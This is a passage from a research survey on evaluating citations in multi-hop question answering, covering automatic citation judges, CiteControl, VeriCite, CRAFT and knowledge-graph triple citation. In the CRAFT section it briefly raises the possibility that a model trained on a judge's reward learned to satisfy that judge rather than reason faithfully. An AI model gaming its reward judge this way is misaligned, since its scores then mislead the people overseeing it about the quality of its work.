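The paper's main conclusion is that language models fill gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. The best support comes from a third dataset, on school science. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was given only the fact that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth, and it accepted the claim that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer. GPT-4o correctly rejected just 34.4% of the incomplete sets of evidence in that dataset.

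On MuSiQue, by contrast, GPT-4o's main error was rejecting correct citations. It would have credited fewer than half of the answers from a system that cited exactly the gold paragraphs for all 500 questions.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct judgments, because some of MuSiQue's gold paragraphs don't state the needed fact. One claim in *InteGround* is that three carmakers opened American assembly plants in 1981. According to the gold paragraph, the companies, "affected by the 1981 voluntary export restraints", opened plants a decade after the 1973 oil crisis. The 1981 date applies to the restraints, not the plants, so it is reasonable for a judge to reject this evidence. On HotpotQA, a judge that accepts an "incomplete" set of evidence may also be right if the missing sentence wasn't needed.

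### Checking one citation and choosing them all

A judge can also add citations to a finished answer by checking each available document. Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025), in *CiteVerifier*, compared this method with simpler checks on HotpotQA. They used 100 correct answers written by a language model, made a false version of each, and translated the set into Polish. Every answer came with ten documents, two of them relevant.

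When the judges saw all of a sentence's cited documents together, GPT-4o was right 87.7% of the time in English and TRUE 85.7%. In Polish, GPT-4o fell to 83.9% and TRUE, which was trained for English, to 75.8%. TRUE's English score probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had used TRUE to filter the answers before checking them by hand.

The next test presented one document at a time and accepted partial support. The best language models were correct about 86% of the time. TRUE recognized only 39% of the good citations, since most claims needed two documents. This matters for ALCE's precision score, which uses TRUE to test whether a passage supports a statement on its own.

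Choosing the complete set of citations was harder. When Command R+ judged each of the ten documents separately, it judged 95.8% of documents correctly but chose exactly the right set for only 68% of sentences. Small error rates add up over ten documents. If the errors were independent, 95.8% accuracy on each document would give a perfect set about 65% of the time. GPT-4o did better when it saw the whole list at once, getting 81% of sets exactly right in English and 76% in Polish.

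*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found a similar problem when an entailment model had to tell single gold paragraphs from distractors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 on HotpotQA paragraphs that contain the answer and 0.65 on the other gold paragraphs. A paragraph that contains the answer may not support the whole claim, because the claim also depends on the other gold paragraph.

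### The same citations, different verdicts

Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges score the same answers to questions about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. In a closer comparison of three judges, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged as unsupported.

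Such disagreement is less surprising when most citations are good. Suppose 90 of 100 citations are good and a judge correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It will flag nine good citations and nine bad ones as bad, so half of its flags will be wrong. A second judge with the same accuracy may wrongly flag nine other good citations.

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate to strict judges rejecting good citations. On scientific claims labeled by people, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported ones. But that error rate can't also apply to the literature answers, because a judge that rejected 75% of good citations would flag at least 75% of all citations, far more than the 18% observed. A judge's accuracy on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

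The problem persists with newer models. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, on 624 citations. Many of the claims contained deliberate errors. The judges' F1 for recognizing factual support ranged from 65 to 75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. They caught most of the planted errors, including about 86% of the subtlest, but rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. All the citations came from one artificial report, and only about 115 were good according to the human-reviewed labels, so these rates may not be typical.

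Other recent results are more favorable. Wang and colleagues report that their judge, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, agreed with human annotators on 81.0% of 200 statements. In *GANDR* (2026), a judge of legal answers checked one assertion at a time and had an F1 of 83.7 for finding those that needed attention. That test included the 131 assertions on which two law-trained annotators agreed and left out 17 on which they disagreed.

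Human labels can also be wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of answers from 45 submitted system runs. The judgments differed mainly on partial support. Another person who reviewed disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge, who had sometimes missed information in the passage. Some apparent errors by automatic judges may therefore be errors in the human labels.

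### Is support enough?

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that an automatic judge would still evaluate citations poorly even if it could perfectly detect whether a source supports a statement. For example, a science-fiction script may correctly explain inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source. A judge that sees only the cited script can't compare it with the textbook. It may also give no credit to a source that gives partial support when nothing better exists, or penalize a sentence that needs no citation because it only repeats the question.

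To measure what people value, Xu and colleagues collected ratings for 1,200 answers by four language models. The questions came from ASQA and two other sets that call for long answers. Three annotators saw all the retrieved passages, suggested changes to the citations, and rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. They agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then compared the ratings with automatic scores on 1,000 of the answers:

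| Automatic score | Correlation with people, per statement | Correlation with people, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, judged by TRUE | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| Citation recall, judged by GPT-4o with credit for partial support | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval's own score, using GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

CiteEval's score comes closest to the human ratings, but much of the improvement over TRUE doesn't require a new definition of citation quality. The metric in the middle row still measures support, but it uses a stronger model, gives partial credit and doesn't penalize sentences that need no source. CiteEval also had an advantage because the GPT-4o instructions included the guidelines the annotators had followed.

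The argument applies less to the six benchmarks than to long answers from a web search. Short answers have few sentences that need no citation, and the benchmarks' text sources usually all come from Wikipedia, so they differ less in credibility. It still matters whether an answer cites redundant passages or leaves better ones uncited, and gold evidence can help identify both problems.

### Gold evidence as an alternative

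Comparing citations with gold evidence avoids an automatic judge's errors and gives the same result every time, but it counts good citations as wrong if they are missing from the gold evidence. A citation can also match the gold evidence without supporting the answer. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) states that its measure of gold-evidence recall doesn't test whether the cited evidence entails the answer.

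Matching citations to the gold paragraphs is probably safer for MuSiQue, where each question comes with a fixed set of 20 paragraphs, because automatic judges reject so much of the gold evidence. A judge is hard to avoid when a system can search all of Wikipedia.

The two methods can also work together. Suppose 80 of 100 citations match sound gold evidence, and an automatic judge assesses 85% of citations correctly. If the judge checks only the other 20, it should make about three errors, compared with 15 if it checks all 100. Those 20 may be harder than average, though, so it could make more than three.

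Researchers therefore need to test the judge on the kind of citation it will have to assess. Benchmark distractors are convenient examples of bad citations, but they can be too easy to detect. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of unrelated passages from the same scientific papers. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labeled as unsupported, where the cited passage was at least on the right topic.

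## How do question type and the number of hops change citation results?

Automatic judges are least reliable on answers that depend on several sources, so they are a poor way to test how well models cite such answers. Buchmann and Gurevych avoided judges by building CiteControl, a citation benchmark in which every question has a checkable answer and recorded gold evidence. Its main score is filtered recall, the average share of gold documents that a model cites on questions it answered correctly.

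Each question comes with 20 documents. The model gives a short answer, followed by the numbers of the documents needed to verify it. The benchmark varies the type of reasoning, which may involve a single document, a chain of documents, or separate facts that the model has to combine. It also varies whether the answer appears word for word in the evidence.

| Dataset | Questions | Gold evidence | Does the answer appear in it? |
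|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | About documents that models are unlikely to have seen | One paragraph | Yes |
| Rewritten BoolQ | Yes or no, about invented people, places and things | One paragraph | No |
| MuSiQue | Two to four hops | Two to four paragraphs | Only in the paragraph for the last hop |
| NeoQA, two-hop | About invented news events | Two articles | In one of them |
| NeoQA, time span | How long passed between two invented events | Two articles | Usually in neither |

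The first version of CiteControl, from October 2025, used SQuAD and the original BoolQ, which models may know from training. Buchmann and Gurevych later replaced SQuAD with RepliQA's most recent questions, and had a language model swap the real entities in BoolQ for fictional ones without changing the answers. Without documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 83.3% of the original BoolQ questions correctly but only 45.2% of the rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing.

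NeoQA is less secure against models answering without the articles, since GPT-5.2 chose the right answer to 46.7% of its questions that way. The events are invented and random guessing among the six options would get about 17%, so the wording of the questions and options must give away some of the answers.

### One source or several

The table shows filtered recall for seven of the 18 models in the revised version:

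| Model | RepliQA | Rewritten BoolQ | NeoQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 8.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 94.5 | 96.1 | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 61.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 61.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 80.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 81.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 87.0 |

Most of these models cite a single source almost perfectly, but all of them do much worse when the answer needs several. Wrong answers explain only part of the drop. Qwen3 32B had a recall of 62.5 over all of MuSiQue and 76.1 on the questions it answered correctly, which is still 24 points short of 100.

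On MuSiQue, a model that cited only the paragraph containing the answer would have a recall of 50 on two-hop questions, 33 on three-hop questions and 25 on four-hop questions. Bänziger and colleagues counted 1,252 two-hop, 568 three-hop and 246 four-hop questions in the unbranched part of the validation set, so this model would average about 42 on them. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.1, only about 7 points higher.

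GPT-5.2 was well above it but still left out evidence for 504 of its correct answers. Its average answer F1 was 75.8, so it probably answered about 1,700 or 1,800 of the 2,417 questions correctly, and its citations were incomplete for more than a quarter of those. On NeoQA, the share was about one in eight.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these tests, so the scores may understate what later models can do. Larger models did not always score higher in these tests, as the Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored lower on MuSiQue than the one with 8 billion. The two models were scored on different sets of correctly answered questions, which could explain part of the difference.

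### Yes-or-no questions with one source

The answers in rewritten BoolQ, like those in StrategyQA, don't indicate their source, but most models cited the right paragraph nearly every time. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that an answer's absence from the evidence isn't enough to cause citation failure.

That is true of this dataset, but the task was easy. The 19 distractors for each question are random paragraphs from other questions, so usually only one paragraph is about the right subject. Dragon, a search model that compares the meaning of texts, found the correct paragraph every time when given the question and answer. Because the answer was only "yes" or "no", Dragon must have relied almost entirely on the question. A language model could also find the correct paragraph this way, without checking whether it supports "yes" or "no".

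We therefore can't infer from the BoolQ scores how well models would cite StrategyQA's evidence, which is spread over several paragraphs and harder to identify from the question.

### Which documents do models leave out?

On MuSiQue, models were most likely to cite the paragraph for the last hop, which contains the answer, and much less likely to cite the paragraphs for earlier hops. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a model would typically cite the paragraph that names Hifikepunye Pohamba as Sam Nujoma's successor but omit the one that identifies Nujoma as the first president.

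One likely reason is that the answer's words don't help locate the earlier evidence. On average, the paragraph for the last hop contains 97% of the answer's words, while the earlier gold paragraphs contain 7% to 12%, about the same as the distractors' 10%. A model that looks for a source matching what it has just written will easily find the last-hop paragraph, but it has to retrace its reasoning to find the others.

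In these results, the effect of a paragraph's position is hard to separate from the effect of the number of hops. A paragraph three steps before the answer occurs only in four-hop questions, so low recall for such paragraphs may partly reflect how hard those questions are in general.

Models also tend to cite too few documents. When GPT-5.2's citations on MuSiQue were incomplete, it gave an average of one fewer than needed, and 88.8% of the citations it gave were correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave an average of 1.3 fewer than needed, and 92.4% were correct. The models were instructed to cite all the paragraphs needed to verify the answer, so vague instructions can't explain the omissions.

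Citing more isn't a sure remedy, because the models that came closer to the right number of citations were generally less precise. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was only half a citation short on average in such cases, but 73.2% of its citations were correct. Most models were also less precise in their later citations than in their first, although the GPT models stayed precise throughout.

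NeoQA allows a comparison between two-hop and time-span questions, which both need two articles. One two-hop question asks which process confirmed that an app complied with data protection rules, according to the person who expressed regret over delays in the fictional country of Norhaven. One article identifies the person, and the other reports the process. A time-span question gives two events, and the model has to find both dates and calculate the time between them.

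Most language models had higher filtered recall on the time-span questions, although the answer seldom appears in either article. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that models are more likely to cite both articles when neither contains the exact answer, because an article that does contain it draws the model's attention away from the other.

That explanation fits the MuSiQue results, but a time-span question also describes both events, so a model can look for each article separately, whereas a two-hop question describes the bridge entity only indirectly. The higher recall might come from this difference rather than from the lack of a tempting answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need two-hop questions whose final answer doesn't appear in the text.

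### When the evidence itself is missing

CiteControl gives the model all the gold documents, but a system that has to search for them may miss some, especially those needed for later hops. Mo and colleagues used a judge to check one system's retrieved passages on MuSiQue, and found that they contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. Given the judge's errors, the true figures are probably higher, but the drop is very large.

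Models given all the documents often reach the last fact but fail to cite the first, whereas models that have to search often find the first fact but never reach the last. Adding hops can therefore lead to incomplete citations when the documents are provided and wrong answers when the model has to search for them.

Some of the gold evidence also has gaps. Bänziger and colleagues checked whether the gold documents contain the entities they are supposed to connect. In 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions, at least one link in the chain had no support in any document. For 163 questions, the gold documents did not mention the starting entity. A model loses recall if it omits a gold paragraph that doesn't establish the required link, so even a model that cites accurately might not score 100.

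### Does knowing the answer make citations worse?

A model that memorized an answer in training needs the documents less, so Buchmann and Gurevych expected contamination to make its citations worse. To test this, they asked each model the questions without documents. They treated a question as contaminated for that model if the answer F1 was above 0.7 and uncontaminated if it was below 0.3, and left out the rest.

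On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when they already knew the answer. On RepliQA, contamination helped some models and hurt others. Comparing the original BoolQ questions with the rewritten ones gave similarly mixed results.

A model that already knows that Nujoma was Namibia's first president may find it easier to recognize the paragraph about him as relevant. But questions that a model can answer from memory are probably also easier in other ways. They may have fewer hops or concern better-known people, and this comparison doesn't rule that out. In either case, complete citations are not a sign that a model lacked the answer beforehand. (Whether it used the documents it cited is a separate question.)

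### Finding missing citations with other methods

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to recover the missing citations with a method called Citention, which scores each document and cites those with the highest scores. The score combines the model's own citations, the results of search methods that compare the document with the question and answer, and the model's attention values. Attention values are internal numbers that determine how much each part of the text affects what the model is processing.

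| Filtered recall on MuSiQue | Model's own citations | Dragon search alone | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.1 | 71.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.0 | 74.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1 | 73.8 | 85.4 |

For the Qwen models, attention helped most with the paragraph that contains the answer, while Dragon was best at finding the earlier paragraphs, partly because it searches with the question as well as the answer.

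However, the comparison favors the added methods because they always cite one document more than the gold evidence contains, a number that would be unknown in ordinary use. Models are not given this number and tend to stop citing too early, so some of the improvement must come from citing more documents. Still, the combined method beat Dragon by 7 to 12 points with the same number of citations, so choosing better documents also helped.

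### Where the evidence sits

The models may also overlook a document because of its place in the list. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tested this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, using 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA that each need exactly two documents. For each question, they gave the models 18 documents, divided into beginning, middle and end blocks of six. They put both gold documents in the same block, at varying distances from each other, in one test and in different blocks in another.

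Accuracy depended on which block the documents were in, while the distance between them made little difference. On MuSiQue, accuracy differed by an average of 8.3 points between blocks and 1.9 points within a block. The effect was largest for Mistral's Ministral 8B, whose accuracy was 14.75 points lower with both documents at the end than with both at the beginning.

When the two documents were in different blocks, accuracy was close to that of the worse block. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect".

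| Accuracy on MuSiQue | Both at the beginning | Both in the middle | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 29.7% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% |

Some of this is expected whenever a model needs both documents. If a model finds each document independently, with a probability that depends only on the document's block, its accuracy with one document in each block should be the square root of the product of the other two scores, which is 23.6% for Ministral and 31.7% for Qwen. The actual scores are about two points lower, so the weaker position seems to lower accuracy further. But both models did better than when both documents were in the weaker block, so "weakest link" slightly overstates the effect.

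### Finding evidence or combining it?

To find out why accuracy fell, Zhang and colleagues told the models which two documents contained the answer. This should help much more if a model had overlooked the documents than if it had found them but couldn't connect the facts.

On MuSiQue, the hint raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points when the documents were at the beginning, and by 5 to 12 points when they were in the middle or at the end. It helped most where the models had done worst, which is good evidence that position affects accuracy mainly because models overlook documents. On NeoQA, where position had mattered less, the gains were 0.5 to 6.4 points, and several were small enough to be due to chance.

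With only the two gold documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with an average of 23.3% when they were among 18 documents. Removing every distractor thus recovered only 17 of the 77 points it had been missing, so overlooked documents don't necessarily cause most wrong answers. Some of the remaining errors come from strict scoring, which required answers to match the recorded wording exactly. A looser rule would add roughly 8 to 15 points, but about half the answers would still be wrong even without distractors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hint may also have made the two documents easier to combine by letting the model ignore the other 16.

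More hops did not always lower scores when models were given only the gold documents. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.5% on two-hop questions to 35.5% on three-hop and 32.8% on four-hop questions, but Qwen2.5 14B scored 41.6%, 37.7% and 48.2%. Four-hop questions may leave more room for the shortcuts that MuSiQue was designed to remove, especially when there are no distractors to rule out.

Pointing models to the wrong documents lowered scores on MuSiQue but did little harm on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the type of question. In a chained question, a model that misses the first fact can't look for the second, whereas in a question about two dates it can find each one separately. But NeoQA also provides answer options, which may help a model recover after being pointed to the wrong documents, so the type of question may not be the only cause.

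Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced these problems but didn't remove them. With extended reasoning, Qwen3 8B was less affected by misleading hints, but correct hints still raised its MuSiQue accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Extended reasoning also made the model write about six times as much text on NeoQA.

These experiments measured answers, not citations, and help explain a different failure from the one in CiteControl. If a model overlooks the paragraph about Nujoma, it will often give the wrong answer, and filtered recall excludes questions answered incorrectly. CiteControl's incomplete citations come from questions the model answered correctly. The paragraph's position could still affect whether the model cites it, but CiteControl doesn't vary the position.

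### Checking citations while writing

Other researchers have tried to improve citations on multi-hop questions directly. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built a system that checks each sentence before it reaches the final answer. It works in three stages:

- The model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. An entailment model then removes any sentence that its cited passages don't support.
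- The model considers each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these sentences too.
- The model combines the surviving sentences into a final answer and keeps their citations.

The table compares VeriCite with simply asking the same model for an answer with citations. Each benchmark's results are based on 500 questions, and each cell gives the answer score followed by the citation F1.

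| Model | HotpotQA, simple prompt | HotpotQA, VeriCite | MuSiQue, simple prompt | MuSiQue, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.6 / 35.8 | 42.4 / 45.7 | 12.2 / 17.3 | 8.4 / 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0 / 45.9 | 39.4 / 64.0 | 6.6 / 15.6 | 7.4 / 29.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 47.6 / 40.5 | 47.0 / 50.8 | 14.4 / 23.0 | 12.2 / 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6 / 42.6 | 49.4 / 52.9 | 12.6 / 21.8 | 14.8 / 38.9 |
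| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.4 / 41.7 | 54.4 / 50.7 | 16.0 / 20.6 | 16.2 / 30.8 |

Citation scores rose for every model on both benchmarks, by 4 to 18 points. Answer quality changed less and sometimes got worse, most clearly for Llama on MuSiQue. Qian and colleagues suspect the second stage causes this, because it considers one passage at a time. In the Kinshasa example, a passage that only names the capital of the Congo doesn't answer a question about the date of a coup, so the model may discard it as useless.

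The citation gains may also be somewhat inflated. VeriCite filters sentences with the entailment model TRUE. Qian and colleagues then score citations with ALCE's measures, which use the same model. If TRUE wrongly accepts a sentence during writing, it is likely to accept it again during scoring. On ASQA, removing the entailment filter lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left the answer score almost unchanged.

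### Rewarding models for citing the gold documents

CRAFT instead trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. For each question, the model wrote a plan, a list of the documents it would use, its reasoning and an answer.

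The model earned rewards for following the format, matching the recorded answer, citing the gold documents, and passing a judge's checks of its reasoning. The citation reward was 1 if the list of cited documents matched the gold documents exactly, 0.5 if it included at least one of them but wasn't an exact match, and 0 if it included none. On a four-hop question, a list with one gold document therefore earned the same as a list with three, so this reward favored a more complete list only if it was an exact match.

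The main measure was "faithfulness", the share of responses whose reasoning the judge found consistent and supported by the cited documents. Exact match here applies to the answers, not the citations.

| Model | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, faithfulness | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% |
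| Qwen2.5 7B, full CRAFT | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, no CRAFT training | 53.6% | 83.4% | 61.0% | 96.4% |

A model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same as GPT-5-mini on these benchmarks, and training for faithfulness didn't reduce its accuracy. Most of the improvement came without the judge's reward.

The citation reward doesn't seem to have been essential either. When Liu and colleagues removed the document list, and with it the citation reward, exact match was still 51.9% on MuSiQue and 63.8% on HotpotQA. The full model's average citation reward rose to 0.93 during training, so at least 86% of its lists must have matched the gold documents exactly. The model learned to pick the right documents, but this apparently improved its answers little.

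A response can also be judged faithful even if its answer is wrong. On MuSiQue, 83.9% of responses passed as faithful but only 53.1% had an exactly matching answer, so at least three in ten passed without one. The judge that scored faithfulness also supplied the training reward, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Reassuringly, on 500 MuSiQue responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on average, and 90% of the time on whether the reasoning stayed within the listed documents.

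### Why the scores can't be ranked

On MuSiQue, VeriCite's citation F1 with Qwen2.5 14B is 30.8, GPT-5.2's filtered recall in CiteControl is 87.0, and CRAFT's faithfulness is 83.9%. These numbers look like results on a common scale, but they measure different things under different conditions. (For HotpotQA there is nothing to compare, because CiteControl doesn't include it.)

| | CiteControl | VeriCite | CRAFT |
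|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the model receives | 20, including all the gold ones | Five from a search, which may miss gold ones | A set that mixes evidence and distractors |
| Responses that count | Only those with correct answers | All | All |
| What the score measures | Share of gold documents cited | Whether citations support the sentences, according to an entailment model | Whether the reasoning is consistent and supported, according to a judge |

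In the Kinshasa example, a correct answer that cites only the report of the coup gets a recall of 0.5 in CiteControl but 0 from a strict entailment model. CRAFT's judge might pass or fail it, depending on what is said about Kinshasa in the reasoning.

The low VeriCite scores also partly reflect its search, because the model can't cite evidence that is missing from the five passages it receives. CiteControl always supplies the needed evidence. The useful comparisons are therefore within each experiment, between the same model with and without the method. To learn whether VeriCite or CRAFT reduces the omissions that CiteControl found, researchers would have to run them on CiteControl's 20 documents and check which gold documents they cite.

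## What changes when a model cites knowledge-graph facts instead of passages?

In CiteControl, VeriCite and CRAFT, every citation points to a passage. On WebQSP and Mintaka, a model can cite triples from Freebase or Wikidata instead. A triple such as (Danny Boyle, date of birth, 20 October 1956) contains only the fact, so a reader doesn't have to search a paragraph for it, and a program can check whether it is in the graph.

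A program can also check whether a set of triples supports an answer, without an entailment judge. *Clearing the FoG* defines triples as supporting a correct answer if the question's query still returns that answer when it runs on only those triples. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", the query returns Mila Kunis if the model cites all four triples about her time in the role. If the model omits the triple for the series, the query returns nothing.

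The check works less well for questions that depend on a comparison. Suppose the question is who *first* voiced Meg, and the model cites only Lacey Chabert's triples. The query returns Chabert because the cited triples include no one to compare her with. The same query would return Kunis if the model had cited only Kunis's triples.

### What a triple leaves out

Passages often include context that a single triple lacks, such as dates. Wikidata stores the start and end of a term of office as qualifiers, which are extra details attached to a statement. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) uses the example of finding who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. A triple saying that someone held the office is not enough, because the query has to find the person, the office and the start date, and allow for a term that has no end date yet.

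A triple also gives the reader little wording to judge. A sentence can explain that one actor replaced another, but a triple has only a relation name, which may be unclear to someone who doesn't know the graph. The original source is often missing too. Wikidata can record a reference for a statement, but the reference isn't part of the triple, so a reader who doubts Boyle's date of birth has to look up the full entry.

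### Real facts that don't justify the answer

A triple can be true and lead to the right answer without supporting it. For example, WebQSP includes a question about which songs Justin Bieber wrote. A system that follows the relation for recorded tracks instead of the one for compositions still gives a correct answer when it returns a song he both wrote and recorded, but the triple it cites shows only that he recorded the song.

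Training on answers alone can reward this mistake. When Yih and colleagues trained their system on the recorded queries instead, they gave a score of zero to any candidate that conflicted with the recorded query.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. Asked about the wife of Niall Ferguson, the system correctly answered Ayaan Hirsi Ali and gave a path from Ferguson to his child Thomas, then from Thomas to his parent Hirsi Ali. This path shows that the two have a child together, not that they are married. The same two relations could also lead from Ferguson to his child and back to Ferguson. Luo and colleagues still present the path as faithful reasoning, because they call a path faithful if it exists in the graph. To call something "faithful", Wallat and colleagues also require the source to support the statement.

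A citation can also include one relevant fact but omit the others. *Clearing the FoG* describes a question asking which airline operates the Embraer 195 and is based at the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The evidence is four triples: her father is Jomo Kenyatta, the airport is named after him, Kenya Airways has its hub there, and Kenya Airways operates the aircraft. Three systems answered "Kenya Airways", but one had retrieved all four triples, another only the one about the father, and the third only the one about the aircraft.

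### Several queries can be right

Some systems write a SPARQL query, which researchers can compare with the benchmark's own. This comparison would catch the mistake in the Bieber example, but it can also penalize a good query. In *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, a study of questions that a knowledge graph may be unable to answer, Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found two ways this can happen.

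A question may be ambiguous. If it mentions a person "from" a country, the graph may have one relation for where people were born and another for where they work, but the benchmark records only one interpretation. To make some questions unanswerable, the benchmark's makers deleted parts of Freebase. If they deleted the relation in the recorded query, the benchmark expected the response that no query exists, and a system that found the other valid interpretation lost points.

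Second, two queries can be written differently but mean the same thing. No general procedure can decide whether two SPARQL queries are equivalent, so Sawhney and colleagues checked whether the queries used the same relations and entities and returned the same answers. They say all equivalent queries pass this check, but their error analysis includes some that failed it.

The system failed this check on 46.2% of 500 questions. In 9.8% of all questions, it retrieved the right parts of the graph but wrote a different query from the recorded one. In another 8.4%, it wrote a query although the benchmark labeled the question as having none. Some of the penalties in both groups are unfair, but the paper doesn't report how many.

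Comparing answers instead of queries doesn't fully solve the problem, because two reasonable queries may return different answers. Walter and Bast found such cases when they tested GRASP, which explores a graph and then writes a query. They also found pairs of queries that differed only in the maximum number of results. The table shows the answer F1 for GRASP with GPT-4.1 mini on WebQSP and on its Wikidata version.

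| What the model received | WebQSP on Freebase | WebQSP questions on Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 46.1 | 71.5 |
| Three random examples of questions and queries | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Three examples similar to the question | 71.0 | 79.7 |

Without examples, the model scored 25 points lower on Freebase than on Wikidata. Adding randomly chosen examples raised the Freebase score by 11 points but didn't help on Wikidata. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with Freebase's structure or with the way the benchmark's makers wrote queries. Each score is based on a sample of 200 questions, and the two sets are not identical.

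### KaLMA

In 2023, *Towards Verifiable Generation* introduced an early benchmark for citing knowledge-graph facts, a task named KaLMA ("knowledge-aware language model attribution"). The benchmark has 1,085 entries about people's lives, such as the careers of the biologists Oscar and Richard Hertwig. Each entry has a "minimum knowledge set" of the Wikidata triples needed for the answer, 6.8 on average.

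The model received triples about the people in the question and had to cite them in its answer. If a sentence needed a fact that the graph lacked, the model was supposed to mark it as "not applicable" so that the reader would know to check it elsewhere. The benchmark scores correctness, which is the share of cited triples that exactly match one the model received, as well as precision and recall against the minimum set of triples. It also scores alignment by pairing each sentence with each triple it cites and measuring how often the sentence implies the triple, according to the entailment model TRUE.

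| Model | Correctness | Precision | Recall | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 92.0 |
| ChatGPT | 94.8 | 29.9 | 49.0 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 71.7 | 10.5 | 43.7 | 62.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 59.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 66.9 |

GPT-4 almost always copied its triples accurately, but only about a third of them belonged to the minimum set. Some of the others may still have been useful, because a broad question about someone's career has no single list of necessary facts. Reviewers of 50 entries gave the minimum sets a relevance score of 84% for the detailed questions used in the main experiment and 73% for the more natural versions.

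Alignment checks whether the sentence supports the cited triple, which reverses ALCE's check that the source supports the sentence. If a model wrote that Richard Hertwig was a biologist who won a Nobel Prize and cited a triple giving his occupation, the citation would pass, although the triple doesn't support the claim about the prize.

To test the "not applicable" mark, the researchers removed one, two or three needed triples from the graph. Only about 15% of the missing facts appeared in sentences with the mark. This score is flawed because it gives no credit to a model that sensibly avoids mentioning a missing fact. Overall citation recall fell from 57.1 with the complete graph to 20.4 with three triples removed, partly because a model can't cite a triple it doesn't have.

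### Generating only facts that exist

Newer systems can use constrained generation to stop a language model from inventing triples. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, and software blocks any piece that would not lead to a fact in the graph. This guarantees that a cited fact is in the graph, but not that it answers the question.

Graph-Constrained Reasoning, the system that produced the Ferguson path, first collects all paths of up to two hops from the entities in the question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then writes ten of these paths, each followed by a possible answer. A second model, such as GPT-4o-mini, uses the paths and possible answers to produce the final answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of WebQSP questions, and its answer F1 was 74.1.

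The constraint did remove many invented paths. When Luo and colleagues turned it off on ComplexWebQuestions, a harder dataset based on WebQSP, the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph.

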